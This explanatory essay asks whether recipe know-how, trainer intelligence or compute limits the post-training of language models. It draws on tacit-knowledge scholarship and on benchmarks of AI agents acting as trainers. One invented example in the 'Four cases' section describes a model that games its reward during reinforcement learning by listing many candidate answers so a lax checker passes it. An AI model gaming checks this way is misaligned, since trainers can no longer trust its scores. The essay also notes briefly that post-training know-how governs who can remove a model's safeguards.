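# Recipe know-how or trainer intelligence: what limits the post-training of language models

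## Post-training, its recipes and who runs them

Post-training is the part of a language model's training that turns a raw text predictor into something people can use. It follows pretraining, in which developers collect text from the web, books and code and adjust a neural network until it predicts each next token (word fragment) well. The text commonly amounts to 5 to 50 trillion tokens, according to the lecture slides *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. The resulting base model has learned many facts and skills, but it only continues the text it is given.

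Nathan Lambert, who has led several open post-training projects, gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then runs on into the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant breeding. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built by post-training the same base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Ivison gives a similar example in *Language Model Post-Training*, slides for a 2026 university course, where "What is 2+2?" continues with more exercises of the same kind. This is a good prediction, because one exercise usually follows another on a web page, but it doesn't answer the question.

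*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI systems can post-train small models, offers some evidence on how much of a finished model's ability comes from post-training and how much was already in the base model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, its four base models averaged 20.4%, while the versions post-trained by the models' own developers averaged 87.0%. Yet the same base models reached 45.0% when the prompt held worked examples in plain text, without chat formatting, so a fair part of the gap was due to format. Lambert uses the term "elicitation view" for the idea that the base model holds most of the potential and post-training draws it out. One of his examples is Ai2's small model OLMoE, whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when the team redid little besides the post-training. He now thinks the view fits light post-training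 better than the compute-heavy kind that leading laboratories do.

### Three ways to train

Most post-training combines three methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. The trainer shows it a request, such as "Translate 'good morning' into French", with the reply "Bonjour", and adjusts the model to make that reply more probable. The objective is next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but the text is much more carefully chosen.

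Preference tuning trains a model on comparisons between replies. For example, a user writes that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One reply tells them to stop overthinking it, and another sympathises and suggests a single practice run. If raters prefer the second, training makes replies like it more likely and replies like the first less likely. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network called a reward model learns to predict the raters' choices, and the language model then trains against its scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model. Both methods use an approximation of what people want, and optimizing it too hard makes the model worse, so trainers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

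Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies where a program can check the result, so nobody has to supply a sample answer. For example, the model writes a function to reverse a list, the program runs it on a few test lists, and the attempt earns a reward if every test passes.

### What a recipe contains

A recipe is the full set of choices in a post-training effort. The Ai2 team documented one at length in *Tulu 3* (2024), and its table of contents alone runs through prompt collection, separate data for each stage, settings, and two sets of evaluations. In general a recipe has these parts:

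- The data mixture, meaning the proportions in which different kinds of examples go in. For one SFT stage of its reasoning model R1, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used roughly three parts reasoning problems to one part general requests.
- Hyperparameters, the settings fixed before a run starts. The learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the model, is the best known. DPO appeared in May 2023 and produced no model of much consequence until that autumn. The breakthrough models, Lambert writes, all depended on finding a lower learning rate.
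- The order of stages, and which saved copy of the model (checkpoint) each stage starts from.
- An evaluation suite. The Ai2 team kept a second, unseen set of tests apart from the ones it used during development, to find out whether its decisions had merely fitted the first set.
- Stopping rules. DeepSeek ran R1's main reinforcement learning stage "until convergence", and anyone who wants to repeat it has to turn that phrase into a number.
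- Infrastructure, the software and machines that generate attempts, score them and update the model. In figures from Microsoft AI that Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, reproduces, the median attempt at a maths or science problem took 7 minutes and a single turn. For software engineering it was 93 minutes and 249 turns. A system built for the first kind of task could leave a lot of expensive chips waiting on the second.

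An invented problem shows where these choices arise. *A baker fills 14 boxes with 6 rolls each and has 5 rolls left over. How many rolls did she bake?* The answer is 89.

For SFT, the trainer needs a worked solution to each problem for the model to imitate, written by a person or a stronger model. The solution might be one line long or ten, but it should always end the same way, perhaps with "Answer: 89" on a line of its own. The trainer then decides how many such problems to mix with the translations, poems and requests for advice. Too few leave the model poor at arithmetic, and too many may make it answer requests for poems with numbered steps. The trainer also sets the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Setting these too low hardly changes the model, and setting them too high makes it lose some of what it had learned. Finally, the trainer tests the model on problems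 that were not in the training data (23 boxes of 4, with 3 left over) and picks a checkpoint to carry forward.

RLVR discards the worked solution and keeps only the final answer, 89. Suppose the model writes eight attempts. Five end in "89", two leave out the leftover rolls and end in "84", and one ends in "eighty-nine", which a checker that compares digits marks wrong. The update then makes the five rewarded attempts more probable and the other three less probable, so the trainer has to notice the checker's error and fix it, or training will push against correct reasoning. If all eight attempts had been marked right, the model would have learned nothing from the problem under the most common algorithms, so the trainer also needs problems of about the right difficulty for the model's current stage of training. The order of stages matters too, because without SFT first, the base model might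 ramble past the answer and never write a final line for the checker to find.

Then the trainer has to decide when to stop. Suppose that after a thousand updates the maths score is still rising slowly, but replies to everyday questions have doubled in length. An evaluation suite that tests only maths will show the higher score but not the longer replies.

### How the standard recipe changed

The first widely copied recipe was OpenAI's for InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It had three steps: SFT on what Lambert puts at about ten thousand examples, a reward model trained on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 more prompts. Meta's Llama 3 (July 2024) went through six rounds of training. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that each round trained a reward model,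 used it to pick the best of several sampled answers, and then applied SFT and DPO. Tülu 3, four months later, had a simpler structure and used much more data than InstructGPT, with about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs, and a short last stage on some ten thousand checkable prompts, which the team named RLVR. DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) made large-scale reinforcement learning the centre of the recipe, with SFT in support. In 2026 the pattern changed again, beginning with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. In the new pattern, the laboratory trains separate specialists in areas such as maths, code and search, then trains one final model to match them all (multi-teacher distillation). DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each use more than ten specialists. Microsoft instead combined three specialists by ordinary SFT for its MAI-Thinking-1. Lambert notes that matching a past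 model's characteristics takes less data as its recipe ages.

### Who the trainer is

The trainer is whoever designs and runs all this, not the model being trained. Until recently the trainer was always a group of people. A small team could manage a recipe as complex as InstructGPT's, while leading models now involve tens to hundreds of people and millions of dollars in data and computing. The size of the group also affects the recipe. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a podcast episode between two former Ai2 colleagues, Lambert says the institute's Olmo 3 recipe is simple partly because Ai2 could not staff as many parallel strands of work as a company can.

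The trainer is now often an AI agent, meaning a model that acts through tools over many steps. Rank and colleagues give each agent a base model, a target benchmark, a terminal with internet access, one H100 GPU and ten hours, but no starter code, training data or settings. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried to make the small model Gemma-3-4B better at writing Python functions. It began training on 203,178 examples and lost almost six hours when the job timed out at 38%. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, doubled the batch size, found a missing configuration file and reached a score of 28.7%. A last run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%, up from zero at the start. Model usage cost $4.62. This is a respectable result for a trainer without instructions, though an engineer who had done this before might have estimated the running time first.

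Agents have begun to work on much larger models too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-tier Anthropic model, post-trained an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the checkpoint came close to the released model's scores on the ten kinds of misbehaviour the researchers measured. They did not test how well it worked as a general assistant.

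### Experience, intelligence or compute

One view is that experience limits trainers. A good recipe, on this view, comes from many failed runs, most of which nobody wrote up, and a cleverer assistant adds little because nobody can deduce the missing facts. Lambert says on Interconnects that both companies and nonprofits ask for his advice, but that he doesn't know how to give any without spending twenty hours a week inside the details of their recipe. He describes an established recipe as fairly stable to tinker with and hard to rebuild from scratch. Timbers adds that the teams behind two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, both vary the temperature (the randomness of the model's attempts) over the course of training. One team maintains that it must start high and fall, and the other that it must start low and rise. Finding out which suits a third model takes an experiment, because reasoning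 harder about the two papers won't settle it.

Experimental evidence also supports this view. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a system that gives agents a library distilled from more than 300 papers on training and has them change one component at a time. GLM-5.2 scored 39.0 on PostTrainBench with this system, compared with 31.7 in an ordinary coding agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.2 without the library. The library was only part of the change, so the whole gain can't be attributed to it.

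The other answer is that the trainer's intelligence is the limit. People discovered every recipe by reading, forming guesses and running experiments, and a clever enough trainer can work out what it was not told in the same way. The scores of agents without recipes support this. On PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 9.9, Opus 4.5 at 17.1 and Opus 4.6 at 23.2, and by November 2026 *TrainExplorer* had reported 32.9 for Opus 4.8. The developers' own versions score 51.1. Newer models have probably also read more about training, so intelligence may not explain the whole rise. Chen and colleagues collected ideas for curbing misbehaviour in small models from 28 experienced safety researchers, and agents built on Opus 4.8 found better methods for all seven problems the ideas addressed. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea didn't improve their results. The comparison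 favoured the agents, since the researchers had up to eight hours and no chance to revise, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The agents also had a survey of the published literature, so they could draw on other people's experience.

Recipe know-how and trainer intelligence may not be the only limits. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether missing experience or insufficient reasoning explained where agents fall short. They concluded that the main problem was instead the agents' failure to abandon a plan that had stopped working.

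Compute is a third possible limit on post-training. DeepSeek spent 147,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1, while a PostTrainBench agent gets ten. Lambert reports that in current research on scaling reinforcement learning, a single ablation (a run that changes one ingredient to measure its effect) can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. In a chart Lambert shows in his November 2026 talk, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. Lambert thinks complete post-training at the frontier is fast moving out of reach for groups without such resources. Compute can also partly substitute for recipe know-how and trainer intelligence, because a trainer with plenty of it can find out by trial what a more experienced one already knows.

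Whether experience or intelligence limits post-training affects who can modify a model, either to improve it or to remove its safeguards. If experience is the limit, a practised team with a mediocre AI assistant can do it, while a novice with the best AI mostly can't. If intelligence is the limit, success depends on access to the most capable AI.

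## What makes know-how tacit

If an experienced team could write down and share everything it knows about post-training, a novice or an AI agent could read it, and experience would no longer be scarce. The view that experience limits trainers therefore depends on how much of that experience can't be written down. Philosophers and sociologists call this part tacit knowledge, and they disagree about how large it is and why it exists.

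### Knowing how and knowing that

The modern discussion starts with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. Someone can know that a bicycle stays up because the rider steers into the fall, and still be unable to ride one.

Ryle attacked the idea that people act intelligently by first considering the relevant truths and then applying them. Suppose a chess player could make a good move only after considering some truth about chess. People can also consider truths well or badly (the player might dwell on a maxim that is true but irrelevant to the position). To consider them well, the player would first have to consider another truth, about which truths are worth considering, and so on without end, so the player would never move. Ryle concluded, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia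 of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* quotes, that "knowing how" cannot be defined in terms of "knowing that".

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, coined the term "tacit knowledge". He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. For example, people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't list the features they recognized it by.

Navarro (2019) writes that Ryle's view became something like a consensus until Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson unexpectedly attacked it. *Knowing How* (2001) argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. The regress arises only if considering a truth is a deliberate act, because only deliberate acts require know-how. But someone who opens a door uses the knowledge that the handle turns without deliberately considering it. Stanley and Williamson reply that if the considering just happens, it requires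 no further know-how and the regress stops. On their account, a person who knows how to ride a bicycle knows of some way that it is a way to ride one, and grasps this in a practical manner.

Resolving this dispute would settle little about what documents can pass on. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that know-how is knowledge of a truth, that truth may have the form "*this* is how you do it", which is no use on paper to someone who can't see what "this" refers to. And a written recipe can be all that a competent cook needs to make a new dish, even if Ryle is right. So it is better to ask directly whether a document would pass on a particular piece of know-how.

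### Collins's three kinds

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This definition covers two very different cases. If nobody has written the knowledge down but someone could, the gap can be fixed quickly, but if nobody could write it down, the only way to get it is to spend time with people who have it.

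In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is whatever people could describe if they made the effort. It is tacit "for no deep reason", as Collins puts it in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers. Someone may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realise what the learner needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle, though science could in principle describe it. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language or the give and take of cycling in traffic, and people acquire it by living among those who have it. Collins thinks only this kind will resist explanation for the foreseeable future, though he allows that some genius might explain it tomorrow.

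He also admits that his earlier writing did not distinguish the three. They are easy to confuse because in each case the learner needs contact with someone who already has the knowledge.

### The laser

The best-known evidence for tacit knowledge in science comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which traced how the design of the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, reached Britain. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, announced the laser in 1970. It was fairly cheap, at perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, interviewed their staff, and later visited the North American laboratories that had supplied the knowledge.

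Several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. People also told Collins about two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser, both of which failed.

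The missing detail could be very small. The laser needed a capacitor about as big as a car battery, and anyone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench. That made the lead to the top electrode too long, so its inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current) was too high and the laser didn't work. People who had seen a working laser copied its metal frame, which held the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. Collins and Thorne (2026) point out in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that they could do this without understanding inductance.

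Contact with an expert could also mislead. One source laboratory handed out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, which one of the learners found impossibly difficult. But the lasers also worked at another British laboratory, which had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and at an American one, which had used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

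The main objection to the case comes from Collins himself. He now classes a lot of what the laser builders lacked as relational, and the point about inductance can be put in one short instruction, to keep the lead short. So the study shows that the documents of the time failed, not that no document could have succeeded. The laboratories were also competing, and one scientist told Collins that he always told visitors the truth, "but not the whole truth". By the time Collins published, a far more detailed article had appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory was building a laser from it, though its staff first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances.

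The go-betweens' failure is harder to attribute to concealment, since nothing suggests that they were hiding anything. But someone who has never built the laser may not know which details matter, so their failure could be relational too. With only two go-betweens, the evidence is limited in any case.

### The weapons designers

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if weapons design depends on skills that pass from person to person, a world that stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough would lose the ability to do so. Anyone who wanted to regain it would have to reinvent much of it, even with the old documents.

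Some of their evidence, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), is historical. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the first bomb. Within about three years his laboratory at Los Alamos had a technical staff of around 3,000, partly because practical matters that had looked simple turned out to be difficult.

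The rest comes from the spread of weapons to other countries and from interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of the weapons laboratories. The designers spoke of "judgment", a feel for which parts of their computer models to trust, and one said that a newcomer needed five years to become useful. Another had tried and failed to put all of this into a classified textbook. "It's too dynamic", he explained. MacKenzie and Spinardi caution that some of this testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and that an elite has reasons to describe its skills as irreplaceable.

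The spread of nuclear weapons is also the main difficulty for the thesis. Several countries built a bomb without much contact with earlier builders, and their first tests all seem to have worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this counts against a strong version of their view, but answer that copying was slow even with good documents. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American design from a spy and still took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the original project. But the Soviets also had to create a nuclear industry in that time, so the delay is weak evidence about design skill.

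Another objection comes from an American government experiment, described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. The Livermore laboratory picked three young physicists for their ignorance of nuclear weapons, gave them only unclassified information, and asked for a credible design, which they produced. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is largely about the distance between a design on paper and a working device. Still, three clever newcomers got a long way without an apprenticeship, much as the view that intelligence is the limit would predict. More recently, Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, gives tacit knowledge a smaller role, treating its erosion as one element of lasting disarmament, alongside the unravelling of materials, institutions and much else.

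### Secret, unwritten and unwritable

Unlike building lasers or bombs, post-training takes little manual skill. The trainer's decisions reach the computer as data files, code and settings, and the results come back as numbers and text. Post-training therefore involves almost none of what Collins calls somatic tacit knowledge. The closest example is an experienced engineer's ability to see at a glance from a graph that a run is in trouble, but a program can also read the numbers behind the graph.

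Relational tacit knowledge is very common, and it takes two forms that leave outsiders equally stuck but need different remedies. If a company hides its data mixture, a document exists, and a leak or a change of policy would release it. If an engineer never thought to mention a setting, there is no document to release, and someone has to write one, though that would be easy to do.

Collins counts secrets as tacit, which is a slightly odd use of the word, since the same recipe is then tacit for a rival but explicit for the company that owns it. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, thinks such cases deserve more attention than Collins gives them, because they show how unclear the line between tacit and explicit is. For post-training, it seems clearer not to count secrets as tacit.

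Know-how often goes unwritten simply because people have little incentive to write it down. The economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000), who were sceptical of their colleagues' use of "tacit", made writing down knowledge an economic subject of its own in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*. Writing up a failed training run takes time, brings the author little credit, and may help a competitor.

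On Collins's account, the only tacit knowledge that nobody could write down is the collective kind. His example is a master baker. He argues that a machine can take over much of the baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that depends on the society that eats the bread.

Post-training involves many such judgements, like whether a reply sounds condescending or whether a joke is all right in a message to someone whose dog has died. No rulebook covers these questions, but trainers can collect examples instead. A preference dataset holds many thousands of comparisons by people who have the relevant social sense, and a model trained on it picks up a good part of that sense without anybody putting it into words. So it may be possible to pass on knowledge in a file even when nobody can state it as rules.

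### Four cases

Suppose a public configuration file contains the line "learning_rate: 5e-7". This knowledge is explicit, and anyone can copy it. But the number worked for one model, one dataset and one batch size, and the file doesn't show how to adjust it for a model ten times larger. A longer document could, for instance a table of the rates somebody tried on models of different sizes and what happened each time. Until someone publishes a number like this, not knowing it can hold up a whole field, as happened with direct preference optimization in 2023. In that respect it resembles the short lead on the laser.

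*An unpublished data mixture* is only a secret, because a leaked page with the proportions would pass on whatever the company had written down. The reader would also want the data, since "40% maths" means little without knowing which problems those were and how the team filtered them. The page might not explain why 40% was right, but quite possibly nobody at the company knows more than that 30% and 50% did worse. Similarly, one laser builder told Collins that he had four theories of how the device worked, and that they contradicted each other.

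*The sense that a rising reward curve is suspicious* looks much more like the weapons designers' judgment. Suppose the share of rewarded attempts in a reinforcement learning run on arithmetic problems climbs from 40% to 90% in an hour. A beginner is pleased, but an experienced engineer feels uneasy and reads a few dozen attempts. She finds that the model has learned to end each one with a long list of candidate answers, and that the checker accepts the list if any answer in it is right.

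Much of that unease could be turned into instructions. When reward jumps, an agent could be told to read fifty attempts, compare the reward with the score on problems the model hasn't trained on, and check whether the replies are getting longer. People now put such advice in skill files, which an agent reads before it starts work. The instructions don't reproduce the feeling, but they may not have to, because an agent can quickly read fifty attempts after every jump.

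They don't convey how fast a gain has to be before it is suspicious, which depends on the model, the task and the stage of training. Some sudden gains are harmless, such as when a model learns to put its answer on the last line, where the checker looks for it. An engineer who has watched a hundred runs will waste less time on false alarms than one who has only read a page about them. A hundred annotated curves might close most of that gap. It may be possible to write all of this down, but a useful document would be long, and few people have had a reason to write it.

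"Knowing that an evaluation is broken" can mean two things that Ryle would have kept apart. One is knowing about a particular fault, such as a wrong answer in the key for question 14, or a checker that accepts "89" but rejects "eighty-nine". A one-line note passes this on completely. The other is knowing how to tell that an unfamiliar evaluation is broken, which is harder to pass on. A list of known faults will still help people catch many new cases, because evaluations tend to break in the same few ways.

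It won't catch all of them, and some it misses are of the collective kind. Suppose a test of helpfulness gives higher marks to longer replies. That is a fault only if the people who will use the model don't want longer replies. Inspecting the code can't show what they want, so someone has to know the users or ask them.

The four invented cases suggest that what is tacit in the strict sense has more to do with what a good model is than with how to train one, though they can't show how much of post-training is tacit in this sense. Most of the know-how about training looks secret or unwritten, and its status as either can change quickly.

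### What a model absorbs from reading

An AI agent starts work having read far more about training models than any engineer has. Could it have learned things from that reading that none of the authors stated?

A language model could plausibly acquire tacit know-how about training from its pretraining text, which includes many configuration files and experiment reports. It can better predict the number after "learning_rate:" if it takes into account the network size, batch size and method, and has learned how these tend to go together across thousands of other files. The model can learn this pattern even if nobody has written it down as a rule. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. Roughly, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single internal state causes all the behaviour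 that fits the rule. Researchers could therefore test whether a model has tacit knowledge of how to set learning rates by looking inside it for such a state.

Collins and Thorne are much more sceptical. They argue that new scientific knowledge exists at first in conversation among small groups of experts, and that language models get only what people later write. In their main example, Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper that attacked the basis of their detectors. The physicists recognised it as fringe work and chose not to pursue it. Their reasons included never having heard of the journal and tacit features of the paper's style. Collins and Thorne think people learn to make such judgements through years of conversation that no model has access to. They also think models seem to get cleverer because people have written more or have corrected the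 models by hand.

The argument about talk partly applies to post-training. The latest tricks circulate inside laboratories before anyone publishes them, and written accounts mostly describe runs that worked, so a model's training data will include few honest descriptions of failure. But trainers put more of their conversation in writing than physicists at a conference do. They argue in public bug reports and code comments, and some record podcasts that end up as transcripts.

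The claim that models improve only because people write more is harder to accept. Collins and Thorne tested it on chat models from 2025 and earlier, and it fits poorly with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts. A model that had learned this way from training other models thousands of times would have experience closer to a practitioner's than to a reader's.

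A model can also absorb a piece of know-how and still fail to use it at the right moment. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 ran a training job on PostTrainBench that timed out. If asked beforehand whether to time a short run before starting a long one, the model would very probably have said yes and explained why. Ryle might have said that it knew that one should do this but didn't know how to train a model on a deadline. One could equally call the failure a lapse of planning, in which case more experience might not have helped.

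## What trainer intelligence is and how to tell which input is the bottleneck

Trainer intelligence is the trainer's general ability to reason, plan and solve unfamiliar problems, apart from experience with the task. It is hard to distinguish from experience because both lead to good decisions. Suppose two trainers pick a learning rate of 5e-7 for the same job. One remembers the number from an earlier project. The other has never used the method, but she sees in a short trial that a higher rate ruins the model's replies, so she lowers it step by step. They end up with the same model, so nobody could tell from its scores which trainer had the experience.

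*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and treats skill as merely the product of intelligence. A developer can achieve a high score with enough training data or built-in knowledge, without making the system better at learning anything else. For example, OpenAI Five beat top human players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

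By that standard, the less experience a trainer needs to train models well, the more intelligent it is. A fair test would therefore control for experience and use tasks that neither the trainer nor its developers had seen. A person's CV gives a rough idea of their experience, but a language model's experience is harder to estimate because the training that taught it to reason also taught it whatever it knows about learning rates.

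### Newer models have also read more

A new model that is better at post-training than its predecessor usually reasons better and also has more text about training in its own training data, so either difference could explain the rise in PostTrainBench scores from one Claude model to the next.

METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. The contest is about pretraining, but it is useful here because every improvement has a date. METR first gave agents the record-holding code from November 2024 and asked them to speed it up. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and added a change that a person had contributed two records after the starting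 code. GPT-5.5 wrote nothing similar, but some of its changes closely resembled later records, and METR couldn't establish whether they came from its training data.

METR set those runs aside and started again from a March 2026 record, which was later than the training data of every model it tested except Opus 4.8. It also asked the models about subsequent records, and none showed any knowledge of them. From there, Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR repeated the measurements. So newer models kept an advantage even though they apparently didn't know the subsequent records. But they may have read more about optimization in general, and METR made only six such runs.

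The same problem affects ordinary benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, point out that developers increasingly use knowledge of the test tasks during training, which is legitimate but distorts comparisons between models. A chart from their institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, shows newer models apparently scoring higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with the same pretraining compute. After an adjustment for this preparation, old and new models follow the same trend.

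Another way to separate experience from intelligence is to keep the model the same and change the information it is given. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, using 19 tasks from the NanoGPT contest. They gave agents either no hint or one of three kinds, ranging from pseudocode to a text like a research paper. For post-training, Lim and colleagues found that an agent closed 75.1% of the gap to the official model when supplied with experience and 48.6% without it, though the supplied package also included a second AI that reviewed the agent's work.

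This design keeps intelligence constant, but the notes may contain other people's thinking as well as their experience. A note that reads "stop after 800 steps, because replies get longer after that" saves the agent both a failed run and the work of figuring out why it failed.

### Raise one input and hold the others fixed

A bottleneck is the input whose increase would improve the result most while the other inputs stay fixed. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) express this as what economics calls an elasticity, the percentage change in output when one input alone rises by 1%. They would like laboratories to randomly assign amounts of labour and compute to teams, but this would be expensive. As a cheaper option, they propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute,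 and with twice as much of both.

A test has to compare steps that are available, such as switching to a better model or obtaining a recipe, because nobody can increase a trainer's know-how by exactly 1%. The result depends on the size of those steps, so a complete recipe will look more important than intelligence if the stronger model is only slightly stronger. The fairest comparison is probably between steps that cost the same.

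Suppose four trainers each post-train the same base model with the same GPU and the same ten hours. These invented scores are out of 100:

| | No recipe | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker trainer | 20 | 45 |
| Stronger trainer | 30 | 60 |

The recipe adds 25 points for the weaker trainer and 30 for the stronger one. Switching to the stronger trainer adds only 10 points without the recipe and 15 with it. So recipe know-how is the bottleneck here with either trainer.

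Now change three of the numbers:

| | No recipe | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker trainer | 20 | 28 |
| Stronger trainer | 45 | 48 |

The recipe now adds 8 points for the weaker trainer and 3 for the stronger one, while switching to the stronger trainer adds 25 points without the recipe and 20 with it. This makes trainer intelligence the bottleneck. In both tables, the recipe helps and the stronger trainer does better, so identifying the bottleneck requires all four scores, not just evidence of one of these effects.

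### Substitutes and complements

The four scores also show whether the two inputs are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if having one makes the other less useful, as in the second table, where the stronger trainer works out most of the recipe on its own. They are complements if having one makes the other more useful, as in the first table, where the recipe helps the stronger trainer slightly more than the weaker one.

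When the recipe and trainer intelligence are strong complements, the bottleneck can depend on which one a team already has. Suppose the weaker trainer scores 20 alone and 22 with the recipe, while the stronger trainer scores 24 alone and 60 with the recipe. A team with the weaker trainer and no recipe gains only 2 points by adding the recipe or 4 by switching to the stronger trainer. A team that already has either the recipe or the stronger trainer is limited by the other, and gains more than 35 points by adding it.

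Test scores can also make inputs look like substitutes when they aren't. If nobody could get this base model past 50, the recipe would add little to a score of 45 because there were at most 5 points left to gain.

Economists measure substitution between two inputs on a scale where values above 1 mean substitutes and values below 1 mean complements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it for compute and researchers' labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The estimate was 2.58 (strong substitutes) when they counted compute directly, but about zero (almost perfect complements) when they counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models the compute could run. They had only 27 yearly observations, but the larger problem is that the answer depended on how they counted compute. A test of know-how could go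 wrong in the same way, for example by counting pages of notes when only a few pages matter.

Complements matter because they create a ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works with this standard formula, here with equal weights for compute K and labour L:

speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A negative ρ makes the two inputs complements. Suppose ρ = −0.4, which fits an estimate for American manufacturing, and K stays at 1. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the speed approaches (½)^(−2.5), or about 5.7. On these assumptions, extra labour alone could not make progress six times faster.

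Forethought doubts that such estimates apply to AI research, partly because they measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter ones. It cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. But the best researcher has probably also run more experiments than the median one, so this guess reflects experience as well as intelligence.

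### When only part of the work gets faster

If the question is how long a project takes, Amdahl's law gives a simple way to calculate the effect of a faster trainer. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument about computers in 1967, and Lambert has applied it to AI laboratories. It reads:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a post-training project takes ten days, five for writing code and preparing data and five for waiting on training runs. If an agent does the first part ten times faster, then p = 0.5 and s = 10. The speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, so the project still takes five and a half days.

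Waiting now takes up 91% of the time, so it has become the bottleneck. Another tenfold improvement in the agent would save less than half a day, while halving the waiting time would save two and a half days. Cunningham and colleagues similarly expect that, in AI research as a whole, a burst of progress on one component will stall unless the others improve too.

However, the law only holds if the steps stay the same, as they do when an assistant just types faster. It works less well for a more intelligent trainer, which might see after two runs that the other eight are pointless and cancel them, shortening the wait as well.

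### The task, the budget and the starting point

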